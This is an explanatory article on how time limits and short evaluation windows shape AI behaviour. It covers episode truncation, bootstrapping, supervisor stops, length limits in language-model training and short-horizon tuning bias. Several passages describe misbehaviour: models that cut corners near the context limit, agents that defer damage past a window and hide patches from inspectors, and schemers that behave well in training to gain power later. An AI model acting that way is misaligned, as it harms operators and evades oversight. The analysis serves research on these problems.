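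These experiments measure how well agents work within a limit. Nothing the agents do has bad consequences after the limit, so the experiments do not test whether a language model that sees its budget would defer bad consequences until then, as the Hopper does.

### Rushing near the context limit

A language model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. In 2025 developers began to report that some models hurried or gave up as it filled. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, named this "context anxiety". Its researchers had seen Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished even with ample space left (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic described similar behaviour in an engineering post, saying that its developers had to clear the model's context and hand the work to a fresh agent because summarising the old text was not enough. Anthropic's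 *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that the behaviour was gone in the later Claude Opus 4.5. These are developers' observations from building products, without published failure rates.

In a narrower study, *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The puzzles needed up to 4,095 moves but fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then flagged statements in the reasoning that the task was too long to complete. These statements appeared in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of those of Sonnet 4.5, the model in the developers' stories. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such statements.

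Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. Models that voiced the worry overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the model had finished, so the estimates don't show directly that a bad one made it give up. The evidence that training can change the behaviour is stronger. After fine-tuning on successful solutions without such worries, a smaller model voiced them in 34% of seven-disk puzzles, down from 63%. But its accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of those puzzles were probably too hard for it.

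A direct request to hurry can also make answers worse. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models partway through their reasoning and told them to answer faster. The models generally gave shorter answers, but on hard mathematics and programming problems some stopped reasoning at once and answered wrongly. When the interruption came 30% of the way through, stopping early in this way accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.

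Unlike the Hopper's dive, giving up early gains the model nothing, since an unsolved puzzle scores zero and unused tokens have no value. The failure is closer to that of Berliner's chess program, which did poorly by its own scoring, and better training should reduce it.

Newer models still respond to a shrinking budget in different ways. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models replace old parts of their context with summaries, and warned them when space was running out. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and answered, while the other three mostly summarized and carried on. Unlike the false alarms the developers described, this warning was accurate, but Opus could have made more room and usually did not.

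Some models began summarising much too soon when they weren't told to wait until the context was 85% full. At a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically started when the context was 29% full and Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. At that limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than they did when the surrounding software decided when to summarise, while Opus had no comparable drop. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs. If so, summarising early is a habit that was rewarded in training and continues even when there is plenty of space.

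## Bootstrapping past a time limit

Pardo and colleagues recommend partial-episode bootstrapping for tasks whose time limit exists only for training, such as teaching a robot to keep walking. When the time limit stops an episode, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state, as if the task continued. The agent then gains nothing by delaying penalties until after the limit, provided the estimate includes them.

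### Termination and truncation

The algorithm first has to distinguish between termination and truncation. Towers and colleagues define termination as an end that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically because it has succeeded or failed. Truncation depends on time, and happens when the researcher stops an episode that could have continued. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, uses the term more broadly for any end imposed from outside the task, such as stopping a robot that has left its permitted area.

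Reaching a time limit is a termination if the limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, and a truncation if the researcher added it for convenience.

In the race with a set number of laps, the agent can cross the line at full speed because the finish is a termination. If the software reports the same finish as a truncation, with the track and rewards unchanged, the agent learns to drive as though the race would continue. Towers and colleagues note that it then earns less within the set laps but drives more safely towards the end.

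Some episode endings are hard to classify. A robot that bumps into a wall may have failed its task, or it may be able to back away and carry on. According to *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, researchers had not systematically examined how collisions should end episodes in robot navigation.

### The update targets

Suppose the agent receives reward r and moves to state s′. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the update target is

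r, if the episode has terminated

r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when the time limit stops it

The common mistake is to use r alone at every ending without showing the agent the time.

| Method | What the agent observes | Target at the time limit | What it learns to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-awareness | State and time left | r | Reward up to the limit |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | State | r + γV(s′) | Reward with no limit |
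| Common mistake | State | r | An inconsistent mixture of the two |

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, its state always looks the same, and γ is 0.99. Without a time limit, that state is worth 100. If episodes last 100 steps and the algorithm treats the limit as a termination, one target in every hundred leaves out future rewards. The value estimate v then settles at the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99v, which is about 50. The mistake has the same effect here as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.98, which halves the effective horizon.

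### From one "done" signal to two

In code, the mistake often comes down to one word. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives this faulty line:

```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state
```

The variable `done` is 1 when an episode has ended for any reason and 0 otherwise. The line therefore drops the value of the next state at every ending. The correct version drops it only at a termination:

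```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state
```

OpenAI Gym, the library from which Gymnasium developed, used to return only the `done` signal. To find out whether the time limit had ended an episode, a program had to check a separate record of extra information. In a blog post on the change, the Farama Foundation says most users didn't know this because the documentation didn't explain it. In July 2022, its developers checked the first four tutorials Google returned for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a widely used algorithm that bootstraps) and found that only one handled truncation correctly.

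Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers had considered two alternatives: a special version of `done` that carried both pieces of information, and a discount factor returned in place of `done`, as in one of Google's libraries. They rejected both partly because old programs would have kept running without an error, so programmers might not have noticed that they needed correcting. The new version returned five items at each step instead of four, so programs written for four had to change.

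A program that has separate signals for termination and truncation can still bootstrap from the wrong state. Training programs often store episodes one after another, so the state stored after a truncated step is the start of the next episode. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a paper on fast software for these calculations, points out that the value of this stored state can't serve as the continuation value. The program has to supply the value of the state that the interrupted episode had reached.

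Using the wrong state would bring back the incentive to dive. A Hopper in mid-fall and one still hopping steadily would both receive the value of a robot standing upright at the start, so falling at the limit would again carry no penalty.

### The Last Moment problem again

In the Last Moment problem, a time-aware agent jumps from A to B on the final step, so it earns a reward of 1 and avoids the penalty of 1 for each step it stays in B.

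With partial-episode bootstrapping, the value of B is the same at every step, including the last. It satisfies V(B) = −1 + γV(B), so

V(B) = −1/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, B is worth −10, so jumping is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. Staying is worth 0. The agent therefore stays in A throughout, however short the episode.

The algorithm can learn B's value of −10 without long episodes. Suppose its first estimate for B is 0 and each update replaces the old estimate with the target. The estimate becomes −1 after one step in B, then −1.9, then −2.71, and gradually approaches −10. Two-step episodes are enough, since the agent can jump on the first step and spend the second in B. But with one-step episodes the agent never acts in B, so the estimate stays at 0 and jumping appears to be worth 1.

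With a discount factor of γ, jumping is worth 1 − γ/(1 − γ), which is positive only if γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0.4, jumping is worth about 0.33, so the agent jumps at the first opportunity. Bootstrapping removes the deadline, but the discount factor still creates a soft horizon.

The same reasoning applies to the robot that skips the oil on its wheel. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 5 ten steps later has a weight of about 4.5, against a benefit of 1, so skipping the oil lowers the return by about 3.5. This is also true in the last ten steps of an episode, where a time-aware agent would skip the oil every time.

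### Experiments on robots and grids

Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper with partial-episode bootstrapping in episodes of 200 steps. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time, which is 5,000 times as long as any episode it had trained on.

They also compared the method with standard PPO on the Hopper and a two-legged walker. Training episodes lasted 300 steps, and evaluations could last up to a million. They trained standard PPO with the usual limit of 1,000 steps as well. Agents with bootstrapping did significantly better on both robots. But the scores were discounted sums of reward, which at γ = 0.99 depend almost entirely on the first few hundred steps, so the million-step run is better evidence that the learned gait lasts.

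Bootstrapping also accounts for the large gap between the two agents in the Infinite Cube Pusher. If an episode ends with the cube just short of the target, bootstrapping lets the algorithm credit the agent for its progress.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent that bootstraps past the time limit learns to head for the goal worth 50 instead of the nearest one, even though episodes still last only three steps. A cell four moves from that goal has a value of 44.6, compared with 12.0 for the agent that treats the limit as a termination. Even from a cell next to the goal worth 20, the larger goal is the better choice at γ = 0.99 if it is no more than 23 moves away. No episode is long enough for that walk, but episodes start in random cells, so the value estimates can spread across the grid a few cells at a time.

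Replay buffers store past steps so that an algorithm can learn from them repeatedly. Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton had found that a large buffer can seriously slow learning, and Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their tests. In it, an agent has up to 200 steps to cross a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and receives a reward of -1 at every step. With the standard treatment of time limits, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

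Pardo and colleagues explain that the places where episodes time out change as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records become misleading. The rewards in this task probably make the problem worse, because reaching the goal gives no reward and only ends the penalties. If the algorithm treats a time-out as a termination, the last move before a time-out has the same target, −1, as a move that reaches the goal. An untrained agent runs out of time all over the grid, and a large buffer keeps these false goals in the training data.

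### When the effect is too small to notice

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, found that handling time limits correctly did not seem to affect performance. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, including the Hopper and the walker, and varied more than 50 design choices. One of these was how to treat "abandoned" episodes, which the time limit had cut short. For some agents, the algorithm treated the last step as a termination. For the others, it used its current value estimate for the last state in the targets for earlier steps.

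Andrychowicz and colleagues think the reason is probably that the limit of 1,000 steps is long compared with the effective horizon. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99 and every episode runs to its limit. The table shows how much of the agent's discounted future reward falls after the limit, averaged over the steps of an episode.

| Time limit | Where researchers used it | Share of future reward after the limit |
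|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | Infinite Cube Pusher | 78% |
| 200 steps | Hopper that ran for a million steps | 43% |
| 300 steps | Hopper and walker comparison | 31% |
| 1,000 steps | Andrychowicz and colleagues | 10% |

The true share would be smaller for a robot that often falls before the limit, because it rarely reaches the step where the two treatments differ.

Andrychowicz and colleagues scored each agent by its total reward per episode, under the same kind of step limit as in training, so a robot that would have fallen at step 1,001 lost no reward. Pardo and colleagues, by contrast, let their robots continue far beyond the training limit. The large study is therefore good evidence that the correction matters little for scores within long episodes, but it does not test how the agents behave past the limit. In the same study, the discount factor had a large effect on performance, and Andrychowicz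 and colleagues recommend tuning it for each task.

### What the value estimate needs to know

Partial-episode bootstrapping uses an estimate in place of the rewards after the time limit, so it can account for a later loss of reward only if the estimate includes it. For that, the agent must be able to observe signs that the loss is coming. If the warehouse robot can observe how dry its wheel is, the estimated value of its last state can reflect the coming jam. If a dry wheel looks the same as an oiled one, the two states have the same estimated value, and adding that value does not penalise the robot for skipping the oil.

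With one-step updates, the penalty for a jam ten steps later can affect the estimated value of skipping the oil only through the value of the next state. If that state looks normal, skipping the oil appears harmless at every step of the episode. An algorithm that adds up the actual rewards over many steps would at least count the jams that happen before the limit. When the harm is hidden like this, one-step bootstrapping can therefore be worse than complete returns from a longer episode.

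Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, faced a related problem when evaluating robot arms from recorded attempts. Each attempt ended in success or ran out of time after 200 to 300 steps. Counting every time-out as a failure underrates a robot that might have succeeded with more time, especially one that can recover from mistakes. Their method uses the successful attempts to estimate how close each state is to completing the task, then applies these estimates to similar-looking states in timed-out attempts.

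In one test, a person folded a towel with a remotely controlled robot arm. The new method scored more than twice as high as the next best on recognising that success was near. But it was generally the worst at recognising attempts that would fail, because some of them looked like successful ones. In another task, a robot had to place a square nut on a peg, and camera images from good and bad attempts were often nearly identical until something went wrong. All the methods were much worse at recognising approaching success in this task than in a simpler pick-and-place task. When the images do not show the difference, bootstrapping spreads high value estimates from successful attempts to ones that are about to fail.

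Training also has to include the delayed harm. Suppose the wheel jams 1,000 steps after the robot skips the oil, but every episode lasts 100 steps and begins with a freshly oiled wheel. The robot can go 100 steps without oiling the wheel, but it never experiences a jam. Its value estimate for the state it reaches depends on estimates for later states that no experience has corrected. These may be initial guesses or the neural network's extrapolations from states it has seen. Raising the penalty for a jam would not change what the robot learns, because the penalty never occurs in training.

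Varying the starting states can solve this. An episode that begins 950 steps after the robot skipped the oil includes the jam, so the algorithm learns that very dry wheels are bad. Episodes that begin 850 or 900 steps after the skip then end in states that the algorithm already values correctly, so the penalty spreads back to earlier states. With enough overlapping episodes, the penalty reaches the original decision, even though no single episode contains both the decision and the jam. Pardo and colleagues also recommend random starting states for short episodes.

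The discount factor must still be high enough for a distant penalty to matter. The designer also has to know, or suspect, that dry wheels eventually jam, and otherwise has little reason to start episodes with a wheel in that condition. Leaving the wheel as it is between episodes would avoid this problem, because damage could then build up without anyone planning for it.

### Stops by a supervisor

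An episode can also end because a supervisor presses an emergency stop. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained simulated robots to learn from such stops. The agent received −1 when the supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise. Training started from a policy that imitated an expert, and large departures from that policy were discouraged. A program played the supervisor, so the experiments involved no people.

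An experiment in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, tested the effect of the ending itself. The penalty for being stopped was removed, so the reward was always 0, and the policy should have stayed close to the one it started with. But when the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

Pronovost and colleagues explain that ending an episode early also removes all the reward the policy could have collected afterwards, and that this loss outweighs the other terms in the objective. Suppose continuing has an estimated value of 50 and the explicit penalty for a stop is 1. Ignoring discounting, a stop treated as a termination leaves the agent 51 worse off than continuing. If the algorithm treats the stop as a truncation, it adds the value of the next state, and the agent loses only the intended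 penalty of 1. Their method therefore treats stops as truncations.

Under this method, the agent still learns to avoid stops because they carry a penalty, but it also has a reason to keep the useful parts of its original policy. In tests where the supervisor intervened only near the ground, an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, while one also trained to stay close to its original policy learned to land.

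In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) instead wanted an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning already meets their definition of safe interruptibility and that Sarsa, a related algorithm, can easily be changed to meet it. In *Interruptibility*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky roughly describes the approach as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the rewards it expected. This resembles bootstrapping at a truncation.

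### Training without a value function

Some algorithms have no value estimate to add when an episode reaches its limit. One solution is to let the episode run for longer. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, needed complete returns to train a value network that did not yet exist. They extended episodes until the missing discounted rewards could add up to no more than a chosen tolerance τ. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the number of extra steps is

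ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, this gives about 460 extra steps, and the error is at most 1% of the largest possible return. The agent experiences these later rewards directly, so the method doesn't depend on recognising from the last state that a penalty is coming. However, it requires more simulation.

Language models often learn mathematics and programming without a value function too. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one and assigns a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Each answer is an episode, each token is a step, and the maximum length acts as the time limit. If an answer reaches this limit before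 giving a final result, the check can't show whether the reasoning would have led to a correct one.

#### Penalising answers that are too long

The usual approach gives a low reward to answers cut off at the length limit, which treats the limit as a termination. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. The model may then learn to write shorter answers even when harder questions need longer ones.

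The effect can be large at the start of training. In experiments in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of answers initially exceeded a limit of roughly 8,000 tokens and received a reward of 0. Overall accuracy rose during training, but accuracy among the answers that finished fell sharply over the first 100 training steps, then slowly began to improve. Much of the early gain therefore seems to have come from more answers finishing within the limit.

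Both trends can occur together. Suppose a model finishes 60 of 100 answers and gets 30 of those right. Its overall accuracy is 30%, and its accuracy among finished answers is 50%. If it then learns to finish every answer and gets 45 right, its overall accuracy rises to 45% while its accuracy among finished answers falls to 45%.

A shorter limit had a milder effect in *PAEC* (2026). Its researchers limited answers to 3,072 tokens to save computing power, although they describe 8,192 as common. About a tenth of the answers exceeded the limit at first, but that share fell as the model adapted. The researchers acknowledge that the limit may select against long answers and that a larger one might help models that rely on longer reasoning.

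#### Masking them

Another approach is to mask long answers, leaving them out of the update. In *DAPO*, this made training considerably more stable and improved results on a mathematics competition. *DAPO* also proposes a softer alternative, which adds a length-based penalty to the reward for correctness.

Masking removes the unfair penalty on unfinished answers, but it also removes the incentive to finish and does not estimate how those answers would have ended. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and half the answers in a group are correct. A wrong answer that finishes has an advantage of −0.5, while a masked answer has no effect on training. The model then becomes less likely to give the wrong answer, but no less likely to run past the limit. On questions it usually gets wrong, this could favour long answers, much as an agent gains by delaying a penalty until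 after a deadline.

Experiments on coding models in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) are consistent with this. Masking more of the overlong answers made outputs grow faster and settle closer to the limit, though masking 30% of them made outputs grow about as quickly as masking all of them. Performance also rose quickly with more masking and then declined. The experiments do not show whether outputs grew because the models were avoiding penalties for wrong answers or only because nothing discouraged length.

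The benefit of masking also depends on the limit. *Part I* (2025), which compares several training techniques for reasoning models, reports clear benefits at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, models trained with masking tended to write longer answers. In some models, a growing share of overlong answers consisted of repetition that did not stop. A higher limit would probably not have fixed those answers, so penalising them makes sense.

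#### Allowing more room

A trainer could instead let the model continue each unfinished answer until it reaches a result. This is the closest equivalent to extending a robot's episode, and it would show whether the reasoning led to a useful result, but it would take more computing. Another option is to raise the length limit as training progresses.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training of this kind, with limits that included 8,000, 16,000 and finally 32,000 tokens. At the shorter limits, masking helped stabilise training because penalties for unfinished answers added noise. In the final stage, the model trained without masking did better, particularly on coding, and gave more concise answers. One explanation is that good answers seldom needed more than 32,000 tokens, so exceeding the limit was a more reliable sign of failure.

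*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* tried to separate failed answers from those that had only reached the length limit. It masked an overlong answer only if the answer was not known to be wrong and did not repeat itself. Training was more stable and final performance was higher than when every overlong answer or none was masked.

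## Whether a short evaluation window creates the same incentive

People often judge a system over a window that has nothing to do with its training episodes. A company may look at one month's costs, or check whether a coding agent's changes pass today's tests. Such a window creates the same incentive as a training time limit if five premises hold:

1. The score counts only effects inside the window.
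2. The score shapes the system's behaviour, because developers train on it, use it to choose between systems, or tell the system to maximise it.
3. Some available action lowers costs inside the window and raises them by more afterwards.
4. The system, or the process that trains it, can find that action.
5. Nothing measured inside the window gives the later cost away.

If all five conditions hold, the score rewards deferral. Suppose an AI system schedules repairs for a warehouse, and its operator scores it on repair spending over 30 days. Replacing a worn conveyor belt costs $500. A patch costs $100 and lasts until day 40, when the belt tears and does $900 of damage. Patching improves the score by $400 but leaves the operator $500 worse off.

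The system may still not patch the belt. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, separate three stages. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does pick it up. The $400 saving makes the incentive present, but whether it is revealed depends on how developers use the score.

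### Where the argument can fail

An evaluator can include forecasts of later effects in the score, but this helps only with effects the forecaster can predict. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a company that rewards a model now for actions its overseers expect to raise long-term profit. If the overseers judge well enough, the best way to score highly may be to actually pursue long-term profit. But the score still depends on the forecast and not on what happens to the torn belt, so the system loses no score for a patch that only looks like a sound repair.

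A benchmark that researchers run once, after training has finished, cannot have shaped the behaviour it measures, but few benchmarks stay that separate from development. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post about which motives training favours, points out that developers also iterate against tests they have kept out of training. If a developer builds ten versions of the repair system and releases the one with the lowest 30-day spending, the choice favours versions that patch belts, even though none of them was trained on that figure. The developer can choose only from the versions that exist, and Carlsmith notes that this kind of selection may be much weaker than direct training.

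There is some evidence that models come to follow the grader under direct training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents describing different authorities' preferences, and compared the copies' behaviour. Checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. That run had no safety training, and the experiment didn't test time windows. The result supports the premise that scores shape behaviour, but it doesn't show how strongly they do so in a released model.

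An agent might also care about the belt for reasons unrelated to the score. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, which could learn to want as many as possible over all time. Training doesn't favor either goal while both lead to the same score. Once the longer-term goal requires giving up coins in the first ten minutes, training works against it, although Carlsmith thinks a goal can survive some loss of reward. Concern for later effects is therefore most likely to survive training when it lowers the score least.

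In many tasks, an agent has nothing to defer. The answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and no work is left for later. Running a business or maintaining software offers far more opportunities to defer work, so the third premise needs to be checked for each task.

A learner can find the harmful action without foreseeing the harm. It only has to discover by trial and error that months with a patch score better than months with a replacement, and training reinforces actions that score better. A weak learner may miss the difference, but this becomes less likely as learners improve.

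Warning signs inside the window can remove the incentive if they lower the score enough. Replacing the belt scores better than patching it only if an inspector who notices the patch deducts more than $400, or about 44% of the later damage. A fixed deduction for visible patches also gives the system a reason to choose patches that are hard to see.

### The multitask model

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay schemes. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who can measure only part of a worker's job. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. Another is a factory worker who earns a fixed amount per item and so has little reason to look after shared machines.

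In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides time between output, t₁, and upkeep, t₂. The wage is

w = αx + β

where x is measured output, α the rate of pay for it and β a fixed sum. Upkeep raises the machine's later value, but nothing measures that. The effort costs the worker the same whichever task it goes into, and up to some number of hours the worker is content to work without extra pay. If α is zero, the worker has no preference between the tasks and can follow the employer's wishes. If α is positive, every hour moved from upkeep to output raises the wage, so upkeep falls to zero.

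Suppose the worker is content to work eight hours, and t hours on either task are worth 10√t to the employer. On a fixed wage, the worker spends four hours on each task, which is worth 20 + 20 = 40 to the employer. If a piece rate persuades the worker to work a ninth hour, the worker spends all nine on output, which is worth only 30. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the employer owns the machine and having both tasks done is valuable enough, the best contract pays nothing for measured output.

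Their result changes when the worker owns the machine, because the worker then loses money by neglecting it. They give the example of fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King. Franchisees, who have a stake in the restaurant's future value, pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

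The machine's later value closely matches effects outside an evaluation window, but the match is weaker on timing. In the model, the worker decides once how to divide effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that the same solution applies to a worker who can adjust continuously, with effort staying constant throughout. The model therefore predicts too little upkeep all month, with no rush of patching in the last week. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up from steady effort.

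The fixed wage also relies on people doing some unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without being paid for it. A similar tendency in an AI system would have to come from other parts of its training.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They assume that the quality of a task has N dimensions, that the evaluation covers only K of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited budget of effort. More effort on a dimension improves it, with diminishing returns. The system behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight of

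λr + (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)w, if it does not

Here w is how much the designer cares about the dimension and r is its weight in the score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score drives the system's behaviour, rather than aims the system has taken on from its designer. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and generally puts in less.

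If two dimensions are equally important, r and w are both 1, and quality is the square root of effort, the designer would split ten units of effort evenly. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, a system with λ = 0.5 spends eight units on it and two on the other. At λ = 0.9, the split is 9.9 to 0.1.

An evaluation with fewer dimensions than the task does not always cause distortion, although Wang and Huang present it as unavoidable. A single number would cause none if it equalled the designer's own total. Their proof depends on giving the uncovered dimensions no weight in the score. A hard window gives no weight to anything after day 30, so their result applies here, and the theorem predicts that the agent will do too little upkeep.

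They add a fifth assumption for agents that use tools: some share of the possible pairs of tools creates new dimensions of quality. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the dimensions. Many of those pairs may hardly matter, though, and the share of dimensions covered is a poor measure of the amount of harm.

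The theorem doesn't cover deferral. Each dimension in it depends only on the effort spent on that dimension, so the system can neglect the belt but can't improve this month's figures by damaging next month's. The theorem also covers only a single period, and Wang and Huang leave a version with several periods to future work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model does allow activities that improve the measured figure without helping the employer, such as manipulating accounts, and patching the belt would count as one.

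### Neglect, deferral and waiting for a chance

Wang and Huang's weights can still show how much stronger the pull of deferral is than that of neglect. If the score and the operator value money equally, the system counts a dollar inside the window in full and a later dollar at 1 − λ. An action that saves s inside the window and costs c afterwards is then attractive when

s > (1 − λ)c, or λ > 1 − s/c

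| Action | Saved in the window | Cost afterwards | Attractive if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the worse of two equally priced oils | $0 | $900 | Never, if λ is below 1 |
| Skipping a routine inspection | $50 | $900 | 0.94 |
| Patching the belt | $400 | $900 | 0.56 |

Choosing the worse oil would be pure neglect, because the score is the same with either oil. A system driven by the score alone might pick either one. A slight concern for later consequences would lead it to pick the better oil, and a plain instruction might be enough. Patching the belt raises the score, so the system will avoid it only if its concern for later consequences outweighs that gain.

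Skipping the inspection could count as neglect, because it ignores a later failure, or as deferral, because it swaps a small cost now for a larger one later. Deferral is clearer when the system pays to move a cost, as with the patch, which costs $100 and achieves only delay. A system that merely neglects the future has no reason to pay extra for the worse oil. Neglect may still do more damage overall, since it can affect every late cost the system has some influence over, while deferral is possible only where the system can swap an earlier cost for a later one.

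Neither of these is a case of behaving well until nobody is checking. Carlsmith calls an AI system a schemer if it performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. Such a system needs a goal that extends past the end of the episode, because it behaves well now to get something afterwards. The repair system's objective includes nothing after day 30. It would patch the belt even with the operator watching, as long as the score stayed the same. Extending the window to 60 days would remove its reason to patch, while a schemer would keep behaving well for longer.

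Researchers might also tell the two apart with what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls honest tests. In these tests, developers truthfully offer a system control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. In theory, a system that cares only about reward in the current episode accepts the offer, even though this exposes it. A schemer has a reason to decline, since exposure could reduce its influence later. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and Redwood Research doubts that it would by default.

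Concealment alone doesn't prove that a system has a long-term plan. A system that pursues only this month's score may hide the patch from an inspector if doing so earns a higher score. Carlsmith likewise expects some systems with short-term goals to fake good motives to get reward.

### Learning rates tuned on short runs

A short window can lead to bad choices even in a program that cannot scheme. A neural network learns in many small steps that reduce its error, or loss, and the learning rate sets the size of those steps. Researchers sometimes let a second program tune the learning rate by trying different values and comparing the loss. Thousands of full training runs would take too much computation, so the second program tests each value on a short run.

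Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that learning rates tuned this way are far too small. They explain the bias with a simple model, the noisy quadratic. In this model, the loss is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. Each step relies on a random sample of data, so its direction is slightly off. Large steps make good progress along the floor but keep bouncing between the sides. Small steps stop the bouncing, which lowers the loss at once, but they make little progress along the floor.

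In the model, a direction with curvature h contributes ½hA to the loss, where A is the average squared distance from the lowest point. (A further part of the loss comes from noise that no learning rate can remove.) Without momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step over to the next, one step with learning rate α changes A to

(1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

where σ² measures the noise. The first term shrinks as the step makes progress, and the second is the error that noise adds. With only one direction, the rate that gives the lowest loss after the next step is

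α = A / (h(A + σ²))

and Wu and colleagues prove that choosing it at every step is also best in the long run. When several directions have to share one learning rate, the best rate for the next step becomes

α = Σh²A / Σh³(A + σ²)

where the sums run over all directions. The powers of h give steep directions far more influence over this choice.

In this example, one direction is steep, with h = 1, A = 1 and σ² = 1, and the other is flat, with h = 0.01, A = 400 and no noise. The starting loss is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. A greedy schedule always uses the best learning rate for the next step, so its rate starts at 0.52 and falls below 0.1 within 20 steps. A patient schedule keeps the rate at 1 for 200 steps and then lowers it over the last 50.

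| Steps taken | Loss with the greedy schedule | Loss with the patient schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| 50 | 1.80 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 1.41 | 0.04 |

The greedy schedule has the lower loss for about the first 17 steps, so anyone who compared the two schedules within that window would choose the one that ends with over 30 times the other's loss.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, and added momentum. A schedule optimised for the final step reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 63.86 for the greedy one. The best fixed setting also beat the greedy schedule, with a loss of 42.19.

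The trade-off disappears in their model, and the greedy schedule is optimal, if there is no noise or if all directions have the same curvature and noise. A short window does harm here only because reducing the loss as quickly as possible in the short term slows later progress, which is the third premise of the argument.

The same bias appeared in real networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues tuned how quickly the learning rate fell, using windows of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned on 100-step windows left a training loss more than a thousand times as large as the schedule tuned on all 20,000 steps did. The difference in classification error was less drastic, but the network trained with the short-window schedule was still severely undertrained. When they adjusted the rate during training by looking five steps ahead,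 it quickly dropped to very small values, on both MNIST and a set of small photographs. When they removed the randomness from the look-ahead, the rate became so large that training was unstable.

In some early trials, poor tuning left the settings stuck at values that happened to work well. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on this, because a better tuning method would then produce worse networks.

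#### What later work found

The bias remains when many short windows replace a single one. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), a tuning program started with a learning rate close to the best one and adjusted it using a series of short segments. When the segments were very short, the program still lowered the rate, and results got worse. Added together, the adjustments from the segments tended to move the rate in the wrong direction for the full run.

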